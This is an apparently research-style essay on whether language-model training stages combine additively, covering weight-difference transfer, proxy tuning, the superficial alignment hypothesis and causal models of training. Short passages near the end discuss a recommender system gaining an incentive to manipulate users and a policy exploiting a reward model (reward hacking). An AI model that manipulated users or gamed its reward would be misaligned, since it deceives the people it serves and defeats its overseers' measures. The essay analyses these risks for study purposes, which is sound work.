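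Fine-tuning usually changes a large model's weights only slightly. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models in eight configurations and finds a cosine similarity above 0.99 between their blocks of weights. Runwal and colleagues also measured small weight changes after RL. Small weight changes can still have a large effect on behaviour, so we have to test the combined models.

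### Transfer between versions of a model

Gabriel Ilharco and co-authors introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). A task vector is the difference between a model's fine-tuned and base weights, and they added or subtracted these vectors to change what a model could do. All the vectors came from one base model, so this tested whether fine-tuning stages combine with each other. *Chat Vector* (2023) also changed the base model. It describes subtracting Llama 2's weights from those of its chat version, then adding the difference to a model that had continued pretraining in another language, instead of putting that model through SFT and RLHF.

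Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, exchanged differences between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. They compared the results with Meta's own instruction-tuned models, but the two versions also had different fine-tuning. It is more informative to compare what each difference adds to its own base and to the other one, in percentage points:

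| Test | 3.0 difference on 3.0 | 3.0 difference on 3.1 | 3.1 difference on 3.1 | 3.1 difference on 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| MATH | 11.5 | 10.6 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | −1.8 | −1.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| IFEval | 42.1 | 46.9 | 44.1 | 42.1 |

The 3.0 difference had nearly the same effect on both bases, including a similar drop in MMLU. The 3.1 difference lost some of its effect on every benchmark, and most of it on GPQA. These results are close to additive, but this was a fairly easy test of additivity because the two bases scored within 2 points of each other on all six benchmarks before tuning.

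The effects of individual training stages also transferred between models. Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, scored 76.2 on GSM8K after SFT, 84.1 after DPO and 87.9 after RL. When Lin and colleagues added the corresponding weight differences to Llama 3.0, it scored 71.8, 81.1 and 85.1. DPO added about 8 points in the first case and 9 in the second, and RL added about 4 in both.

In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) tried to isolate the effect of RL by subtracting the weights of an SFT model from those of an RL-trained one. Adding the difference to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models raised their GSM8K scores by 2.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points at 7 billion, in single runs. The paper's headline gain of 4.9 points also includes the effect of a prompt to think step by step, which the unmodified model was not given.

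Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, made the same transfer from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The combined model reached about 95% of the average score of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. Their results imply that the transfer recovered about 88% of Instruct's gain over the base model at 70 billion parameters and 80% at 8 billion. However, the old Llama 3 Instruct, unchanged, also reached 95% of the new model's average at the larger size, so keeping the old model would have worked as well by that measure.

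Cao and colleagues also tested whether scores add up by predicting the combined model's score as the new base's score plus the old model's gain from fine-tuning. They report that this formula accounts for over 99% of the variation, but test scores range so widely that a rough prediction can also fit well. On the eleven tests with complete scores for the larger model, the formula is off by 5.8 points on average, while using the old tuned model's score as the prediction is off by 1.2. For example, on API-Bank, a test of tool use, the base score fell from 37.9 to 13.3 between versions. The formula predicts 60.6 for the combined model, which scored 82.9, close to the old tuned model's 85.2.

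A base model's low score can be misleading. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 1.3% on GSM8K, while the 8-billion-parameter one scored 50%. The larger model surely isn't worse at school maths, so it probably failed to answer in the expected form. Much of the apparent gain on such tests after fine-tuning may come from learning that form.

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about an invented scientist, then added the usual fine-tuning difference. The combined models answered 77% of questions about the scientist correctly, while the ordinary instruction-tuned models answered none correctly. The combined models also kept most of their other abilities. But the extra pretraining lasted only 125 steps for the smaller model and 60 for the larger, so the new base models can't have differed much from the old ones.

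### When the bases are further apart

Lin and colleagues tested larger distances with five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. P1, P2 and P3 come from early, middle and late pretraining, and M1 and M2 from the middle and end of mid-training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and added every difference to every other checkpoint. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Added to the checkpoint | P1 | P2 | P3 | M1 | M2 |
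|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Difference from P1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Difference from P2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Difference from P3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Difference from M1 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Difference from M2 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning instead | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

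Transfer between the two mid-training checkpoints recovered 75% of the ordinary gain in one direction and 116% in the other. Transfer from P2 to P3 recovered 43%. Differences from mid-training checkpoints did not help the pretraining checkpoints, and adding P1's difference to M2 cut M2's score from 65.5 to 19.6.

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between checkpoints that are close in weight space, and that stronger models benefit more from it. The second conclusion is less certain because the two strongest checkpoints were also only 6,000 training steps apart.

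Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add a fixed number of points here either. It raised P3 by 36 points but M2 by only 10, presumably because mid-training had already taught M2 much of the maths. Even a transfer that gave P3 exactly M2's gain would therefore leave it 26 points below its score after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data and procedure were the same throughout, so the difference reflects an interaction between fine-tuning and the starting model and doesn't suggest that the stage itself changed.

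Instruction following transferred across the stage boundary much better. OLMo 2's full post-training raised its IFEval score by 52.6 points, and adding the resulting weight difference to P3 raised that checkpoint's score by the same amount. Adding it to a much weaker checkpoint, which scored 2.5% on GSM8K, barely changed the IFEval score and lowered the MMLU score from 25% to 1.4%. That is far below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

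A new base model may also already have the abilities that the old fine-tuning added. Training on Sinhala raised Llama 3.0 Instruct's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 23.3 to 29.0. Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored 33.0, and adding the weight changes from the Sinhala training lowered its score to 32.3.

Further training can repair a bad transfer. Adding P1's difference to M2 lowered M2's score to 19.6, but fine-tuning on the maths data then raised it to 78.6, compared with 75.5 from ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that advantage could come from extra training, since the transferred difference already included one round of fine-tuning on the same data.

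Weight changes do not always transfer between models that share an architecture. *Heirloom* (2026) describes moving users' personal adapters (small sets of added weights) to an updated version of Qwen3-4B, which had different base weights and position encoding. Copying the adapters lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and made results worse for 18 of 19 users. Training the new model to reproduce the old personal model's behaviour kept accuracy within about a point of the old level. In *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), by contrast, weight changes from distillation carried over between post-trained variants of Qwen3-4B, with slight losses on unfamiliar tasks.

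Two separately trained networks can use different internal units for the same purpose. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, but a weight difference taken from the original network would modify the wrong units. Several newer methods try to translate the difference before applying it to the new model. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, use the signs of the new model's gradients to decide which parts of the difference to keep. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) matches the difference's effects on internal activity, which allows transfer between models of different widths. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, align both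 activity and gradients, and note that earlier methods remain well behind direct fine-tuning.

These methods assume less than simple addition does, because they require fine-tuning to have a similar effect inside both models but not to change the same weights by the same amounts. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) offers some support for this weaker assumption in image classification. By its measure, the changes from fine-tuning different models on the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for the changes from fine-tuning one model on different tasks.

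### Adding changes in log-probability

Models of different sizes don't have matching weights, but they may share a vocabulary. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, therefore calculate, for every possible next token,

log π(large base) + log π(small tuned) − log π(small base),

and rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to 1.

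The idea comes from the exact solution to KL-regularised RL, in which training adds r/β, minus a constant for each prompt, to the reference policy's log-probabilities. If a small and a large model are trained with the same reward function and β, the small model's change is exactly right for the large one. In a hypothetical example with β = 0.5, RL raises a small model from 10% correct answers to 45%, which adds 2 to the log-odds. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a large model that starts at 50% gives 88%, the same as exact RL would.

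In practice the method rescales after each token instead of over whole answers, so it is only an approximation even if RL is exact. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any fine-tuned model is the exact solution for some reward, so we can always split a tuned model into a base and a change. Being able to do this is not evidence that the stages are separable. The method's substantive assumption is that fine-tuning the large model would have followed the same implicit reward.

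Mitchell and colleagues tested this on Llama and Falcon models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Combining a large base model with a small model's fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. Increasing only the size of the model that supplied the fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used essentially the same formula to apply changes from Llama 2 7B to larger models. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

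| Fine-tuning | Test | 7B tuned | 70B base | 70B base plus change | 70B tuned | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaFarm | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Chat | GSM8K | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| Trivia questions | TriviaQA | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| School maths | GSM8K | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |
| Code | CodexEval | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
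| Code | DS-1000 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that, for chat, the method closes an average of 88% of the gap between the base and the tuned model across five measures. The small tuned model alone would close about three quarters of that gap, so only part of the 88% comes from adding the large base. Additivity holds well for open-ended instructions and trivia questions, less well for maths and poorly for code, where the combination did worse on DS-1000 than the small code model alone. The code model had gone through further pretraining on code, so the change from its base may have included knowledge that a larger model already had or would have learned differently.

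The change from RL carries over best between models of similar size. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied changes from smaller RL-trained Qwen2.5 models to the 32-billion-parameter base. The changes from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters recovered 40%, 82% and 95% of the gain from running RL on the large model on MATH500, and 13%, 35% and 74% on AMC competition problems. A mismatch in prompts put the smallest model at a disadvantage.

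Post-training can be transferred between models that don't share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts predictions over tokens into predictions over bytes, then applies the post-training of a small OLMo 2 model to Llama 3.1 8B. The combination did better than either the Llama base model or the small tuned model.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the change RL made to a small model as a reward for training another model. RL had raised the small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the RL-trained small model lowered its score from 56.7% to about 50%, but rewarding it for following the change raised its score to 63.1%. The same reward raised the score of Qwen3-4B, which belongs to another model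 family, from 72.5% to 77.6%.

This is good evidence that the direction of the change carries over, but weaker evidence of its size. The log-ratio of the two small models gives r/β, and we can't work out β from the checkpoints. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the KL penalty during training instead of adding a fixed amount.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and co-authors proposed that a model's knowledge and abilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that later alignment training only teaches it what form its answers to users should take. Under this view, known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, the stages are separable because one supplies knowledge and the other supplies style. Their main evidence was that training on 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong instruction follower.

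The results from Mitchell and colleagues fit this division fairly well, since a larger base model mostly improved factual accuracy. Misra and colleagues' finding that eight examples with wrong sums were enough to prepare a model for RL also fits. But critics found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning, which would be surprising if the model only had to learn a format. Others found that training only the output layer was not enough for reasoning tasks.

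Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace "superficial" with a number of bits. They define

C(T_δ | θ)

as the length of the shortest program that can use the weights θ and scores at least δ on task T. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small adapter. Like K, this quantity is uncomputable, so any working program gives only an upper limit.

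Some of these programs are very short. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised OLMo 3 32B from below 30% to 72.2% on GSM8K. Another of 3,992 bits raised OLMo 3 7B's score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4. But high scores can require much longer programs. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, and its best score was 58.4%. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved its score. This may be partly because its post-training included GSM8K's training data.

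Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics by making the target score part of the hypothesis. A task can need few bits to reach a score of 70% and a great many to reach 90%. They also find that training only the output layer produces neither short programs nor high scores, so the failure of this method doesn't show that every short program would fail.

This repair is sensible, but it gives up some of the original claim. The weaker version, that a base model often needs very little information to do a task well, has held up. "Almost entirely" is hard to defend for pipelines with millions of SFT examples and long RL runs, especially when post-training raises a model's score well above the best anyone could get from its base with short programs.

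Even if fine-tuning only selects from what a model has already learned, its effect on scores will depend on the base model. For example, a short instruction to answer in French helps a lot, but only if the model knows French. Likewise, OLMo 2's post-training difference did nothing useful for the weakest checkpoint. Under this hypothesis, then, the stages make separate contributions, but their effects should interact.

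### More than modularity, over a smaller range

A modular stage can change each checkpoint differently. Doubling, for example, adds 3 to 3 and 10 to 10, so a difference measured on one input is wrong for the other, even though the rule is the same. Additivity, where a stage adds the same amount to every input, is a stronger and more useful condition. It lets a developer predict the output for a new input without running the stage, while the argument from the code guarantees only that the stage's mapping from inputs to outputs stays the same.

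The rows that developers can fill in this way are mostly close to ones they have already seen. If SFT and RL each made a fixed change to the weights from any starting point, their order would not matter. Order barely matters for very short stages, but Fu and colleagues found a 15-point gap between the two orders for full stages. So even if SFT makes similar changes to two versions of a base model, we can't assume it would make the same change to an RL-trained one.

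Whether effects add up also depends on the quantity measured, since equal changes in log-odds can mean unequal changes in score. The combined Llama models worked well although their scores did not follow the additive formula closely. A lab that plans to reuse an old difference should therefore compare the combined model with the old tuned model, to see whether the new base helped. It should also compare the combined model with the new base fine-tuned by the same recipe, to see how much performance the shortcut loses. Cao and colleagues' Llama results allow the first comparison but not the second, because Meta's newer model had also received more extensive post-training.

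## Causal models that allow for dependence between stages

Suppose a lab finds that a new RL stage raises its old base model's score by 10 points and its new one's by 18. A causal model in which this stage adds a fixed number of points is wrong, but the lab can repair it by changing the variables, the arrows, the boundaries between mechanisms, or the range of cases it is supposed to cover. Every repair makes the causal model either harder to fit or less useful.

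### Repairs and their costs

A lab that has tracked one benchmark score can also record pass@k, loss on held-out text, or results on individual problems. Bansal and colleagues found that base models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, even across models of different sizes and pretraining data. But estimating the effect of each extra variable requires more checkpoints. If the lab keeps adding detail until the variable is the whole checkpoint, modularity holds, but the causal model can't predict how further training will affect a checkpoint unless someone has already trained that checkpoint further.

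If an early model wrote the data for a later stage or shaped its rewards, the lab can add an arrow to the causal graph from that model to those inputs. As with the rebuilt reward model, someone then has to know how to remake the inputs when the early model changes.

Merging stages makes that rule unnecessary. A lab that always refits its reward model when it changes its SFT data can treat everything after pretraining as one mechanism that turns a base model into a finished one. *Phenomenological Causality* assumes that an elementary action changes at most one mechanism, so if the simplest action open to the lab changes two supposed mechanisms together, the lab has probably drawn the boundary between them in the wrong place. But the merged model can't be used to answer questions about its parts, such as whether the new reward model would have been enough without the new SFT data.

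Another option is to let a stage's effect depend on measured features of the incoming checkpoint. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this for small networks that play chess. They pretrained the networks on human games and used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then ran RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL they fitted the formula

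R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is the share of puzzles solved in single attempts, C is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. f gives R when C equals C_ref, and g gives the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C. If g is 5 points for one checkpoint and 8 for another, the same extra RL helps the second checkpoint more, although both went through the same RL procedure.

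The fit was good, with a rank correlation between pretraining loss and the fitted score of −0.93 at the smallest amount of RL and −0.99 at the largest. The gain per tenfold increase rose with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. The weaker effect of model size agrees fairly well with Bansal's finding that a larger model did not gain more from RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematics showed a similar pattern across 14 checkpoints.

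However, the chess checkpoints in this comparison differed only in size and amount of pretraining, so the results don't show that pretraining loss would be an adequate summary if a developer changed the kind of data. Pretraining loss also can't be compared directly between models with different tokenisers.

The simplest repair is to narrow the claim. Shen and colleagues describe their formula for g as a local trend, because strong models score near the maximum on easy puzzles and have little left to gain. A lab could similarly say that its RL stage adds 8 to 12 points to base models in one family and size range. That claim is good within the range but doesn't cover base models outside it.

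### Arrows between mechanisms

The last checkpoint is a variable in the SCM of training, but it is a mechanism in a causal model of deployment because it turns users' prompts into answers. An ordinary SCM has no arrows between mechanisms, so it can't represent the fact that training fitted this mechanism to a reward.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanised causal graphs, which can represent dependence between mechanisms. Each ordinary variable gets a second node for the mechanism that produces it, and arrows can run between the mechanism nodes. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) calls the version without such arrows the independent mechanised graph, so the usual assumption of independent mechanisms is a special case.

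Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), ends up on one side or the other (X), and either gets cheese or doesn't (U). The ordinary graph is D → X → U. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

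If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse tries to go left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.30, so a mouse that has learned from many trials goes right. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, the probabilities for left and right swap, and a mouse that is still learning will switch to going left. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the mechanism for U, which includes where the cheese usually is, to the mechanism for D, which is the mouse's policy.

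A similar arrow runs from the ice to the policy. If the mouse slips with probability 0.75 and the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse should try to go left. If both the ice and the cheese change, it should try to go right again, so the effect of the ice on the policy depends on the cheese.

The effect of a change also depends on when it is made. If someone moves the cheese after the mouse has stopped learning, the mouse keeps going right and gets the cheese only 30% of the time. Similarly, changing the grader before RL training produces a different policy, but changing it afterwards leaves the model's weights as they were. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, the RL training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

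The exact solution to KL-regularised RL contains the reward r, so replacing r before training changes the policy. Anyone who knows the policy, the reference policy and β can also work out r, up to a constant for each prompt. So in a model of deployment, the trained policy is not independent of the reward mechanism in either sense of the ICM principle. Kenton and colleagues conclude more generally that the principle fails for any agent's decision rule and any mechanism that matters to that rule.

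This is compatible with the argument from the code. The RL program follows the same rule whatever the reward is, and the arrow from the reward to the policy represents what that program does.

The extra arrows can change the conclusions of a safety analysis. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop a recommender system from manipulating its users by training it to maximise predicted clicks instead of actual clicks. The prediction uses a model of each user's original opinions, so in the ordinary graph the system has no incentive to change them. But developers often fit these predictors to past users' responses. If content swayed people differently, those responses would differ, and so would the predictor and the policy trained on it. The mechanised graph contains this path from people's reactions to the policy. A reward model fitted to users' ratings could create a similar path.

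### Criticisms and later versions

The modeller has to decide which variables are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post about *Discovering Agents*, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that the mouse example can be drawn with or without mechanism nodes. The algorithm for finding agents detects one only when those nodes are included. Two of the four people who wrote the 2024 paper had also worked on *Discovering Agents*.

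Tom Everitt, one of those two, replied to Carey that the division can come from repetition. When a game is played many times, the moves and rewards of a single round are ordinary variables, while the policy carries over between rounds and changes through learning. This answer seems good enough for a deployed language model, whose weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

The arrows also depend on which variables the causal model includes. In an example from *Discovering Agents*, a designer draws a blueprint and a factory builds a thermometer from it. If the temperature scale changes and the designer knows, the designer changes the blueprint, but the factory follows blueprints as before. If the causal model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism responds to the scale. In the same way, if we leave out the reward model, RL seems to respond directly to the judges' preferences.

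*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) derives mechanised graphs from a step-by-step description of learning. The derived graph describes the system after learning has converged, but real RL stages often stop earlier. Even a correct model of the converged system can wrongly predict the effects of some interventions, as in the bathtub example.

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict about agency with a measure of how much better than random guessing we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, while one that always does so scores 0.69. The measure is easier to use than the original algorithm, but it only describes behaviour in one environment. A mouse could score 0.69 and still be unable to adapt if the cheese moved, so a high score isn't evidence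 of an arrow from the reward to the policy.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) studies when several agents can be merged into one. In actor-critic training, a critic learns to predict rewards and an actor learns to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither is trained to maximise the real reward, but the paper shows how the pair can be validly simplified to a single agent that maximises it.

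A reward model and the policy trained on it form a similar pair, except that the reward model usually stays fixed during RL. If the policy finds bad answers that the reward model scores highly, a causal model that merges the two into a single mechanism for maximising human preferences will be wrong. A lab worried about reward hacking should therefore keep them separate in its causal model.

Finding the arrows by experiment takes many training runs. Kenton's method tests for an arrow by changing one mechanism, holding all the others fixed, and checking whether a second one responds. The forum post's author estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate counts the pairs of variables, but ruling out an arrow between one pair can require trying every setting of the others. With six mechanisms that each have two versions, the other four have 16 settings,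 and each setting needs two training runs, so ruling out a single arrow can take 32 runs.

### A two-by-two test

Testing two versions of pretraining with two versions of RL needs only four combinations. Here are some invented scores:

| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old pretraining | 40 | 50 |
| New pretraining | 45 | 63 |

The new pretraining alone adds 5 points, and the new RL alone adds 10. If the effects were additive, the two together would give 55. They give 63, so the interaction contrast is 63 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 8. The interaction remains on the log-odds scale, where additive effects also predict about 55.

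Some of the 8 points could be luck. Suppose the score of a pipeline has a standard deviation of 2 between seeds, and each run starts from scratch with its own seeds. The contrast adds and subtracts four averages, so with n runs per cell its standard error is

√(4 × 2²/n) = 4/√n.

With one run per cell, the standard error is 4, so the contrast is only two standard errors from zero. We also can't estimate the standard deviation from four single runs, so the figure of 2 would have to come from other experiments. With three runs per cell, the standard error is about 2.3 and the contrast is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which is fairly convincing. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take 16 runs per cell, or 64 in all.

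The new RL adds 14 points on average across the two base models, and the standard error of this average is half that of the contrast. It therefore takes four times as many runs to measure an interaction as precisely as an average effect.

A lab can save money by running both RL stages on the same base checkpoint. Suppose pretraining seeds contribute a standard deviation of 1.6 and RL seeds 1.2, which combine to give 2. If a lucky pretraining run raises both scores in its row equally, its effect cancels out of the contrast. The standard error with one RL run per cell is then 2.4 instead of 4, and the test needs two pretraining runs instead of four. But the result applies only to those two checkpoints. Another checkpoint from the same recipe might respond differently to RL, and further RL runs on the first one would not reveal this.

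### From the contrast to a repair

The new RL added 18 points to the new base but only 10 to the old. This contrast of 8 shows that a model with fixed, additive effects is wrong, but several of the repairs could explain it. To choose one, the lab needs to find out why the gains differed.

The lab should first check whether it used the same RL inputs for both bases. If it chose new prompts or refitted the reward model for the new base, it can rerun RL on that base with the inputs it used for the old one. If the score falls from 63 to about 55, the interaction came from the changed inputs, and the causal model needs an arrow from the base checkpoint to those inputs. If the score stays near 63, the interaction must come from the checkpoint itself.

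The lab can then test whether a feature of the base model, such as pass@16, explains the difference. If the new base has a higher pass@16, the lab can train the old recipe for longer until its pass@16 matches, then run both versions of RL on the result. If the new RL now beats the old by about 18 points, pass@16 may be the only feature of the base that the causal model has to include. If the advantage is still about 10 points, pass@16 isn't the explanation, and the lab has to look for a finer variable or limit its claims to one pretraining recipe. An advantage of 14 points would suggest that pass@16 explains part of the difference.

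Sometimes the mixed cells don't exist. For example, the new RL stage might depend on a tool-calling format that the old base has never seen, so every attempt fails. Merging the stages is then reasonable, because the lab can only choose between the old pair and the new pair. It knows the new pair is 23 points better and doesn't need to divide those points between pretraining and RL.

### What labs can afford

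With two versions of each stage, the number of pipelines doubles with every added stage, so six stages make 64 pipelines, or 192 with three seeds. Pipelines can share their early stages, so the 64 need only two pretraining runs, but they still need 126 stage runs in total. Shen and colleagues call joint sweeps of pretraining and RL prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. Even for their chess model with 50 million parameters, 2,000 steps of RL took about 160 GPU-hours. A company that could afford several more full-size pretraining runs would probably rather spend the money on a better model.

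Some two-by-two tests require much less training than this suggests. A lab that has just replaced its base model usually still has the old one, along with the post-trained versions of both. It needs only two more post-training runs, one using the old recipe on the new base and one using the new recipe on the old base. However, successive base models tend to differ in size, data and tokeniser together, so the lab will learn that something about the new base matters but not what.

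Using small models makes larger experimental designs possible. *EvoLM* (2025) covers pretraining, continued pretraining, SFT and RL with over 100 models of 1 or 4 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. Other studies compromise on size. For example, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) uses a model with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, partly to keep the computation feasible.

Such experiments can show that an interaction exists and suggest which features of a checkpoint to measure, but they are less reliable for estimating how large the interaction is. Shen's largest pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining Instella took about 1,800 times as many, and Instella is not a large model. The chess models also rarely solved the hardest puzzles, so Shen and colleagues left these out of the overall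 scores. An interaction that appears only in stronger models would therefore have gone unnoticed. Even the sign of an effect can change with model size, as when very long pretraining harmed OLMo-1B but not OLMo-7B.

Some small studies also vary only one stage at a time rather than using a factorial design. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, for example, varied only the pretraining mix in one experiment and only the RL mix in another. These designs can show that each mix matters, but not whether the best RL mix depends on the pretraining mix.

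Tests on a single full-size checkpoint avoid the problem of scale. A lab can train its current base model on each combination of two SFT datasets and two versions of RL, then measure the interaction between the stages directly. The results don't show how either stage would work on another base model. Using several checkpoints from one pretraining run helps a little, but they differ mainly in how long they have trained, so they can't replace a comparison of different data or architectures.

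*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the amount of pretraining needed by running many experiments in one training run, each with its own intervention and outcome. The method requires that no experiment affect another's outcome, and the paper proposes using short runs of continued pretraining to test for common kinds of dependence. This requirement is stricter than additivity. In the invented example, additivity would allow the new pretraining to add 5 points with either version of RL, but this method would require it to add nothing. The method therefore suits small, unrelated changes to the data better than whole stages that all affect the same score.

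A frontier lab can still test a formula from small models on the one large run it already planned, if it writes down the prediction first. With a standard deviation of 2, a score of 63 would be strong evidence against a prediction of 55 and no real evidence against one of 62. If the prediction failed, though, the lab would not know which stage was responsible.
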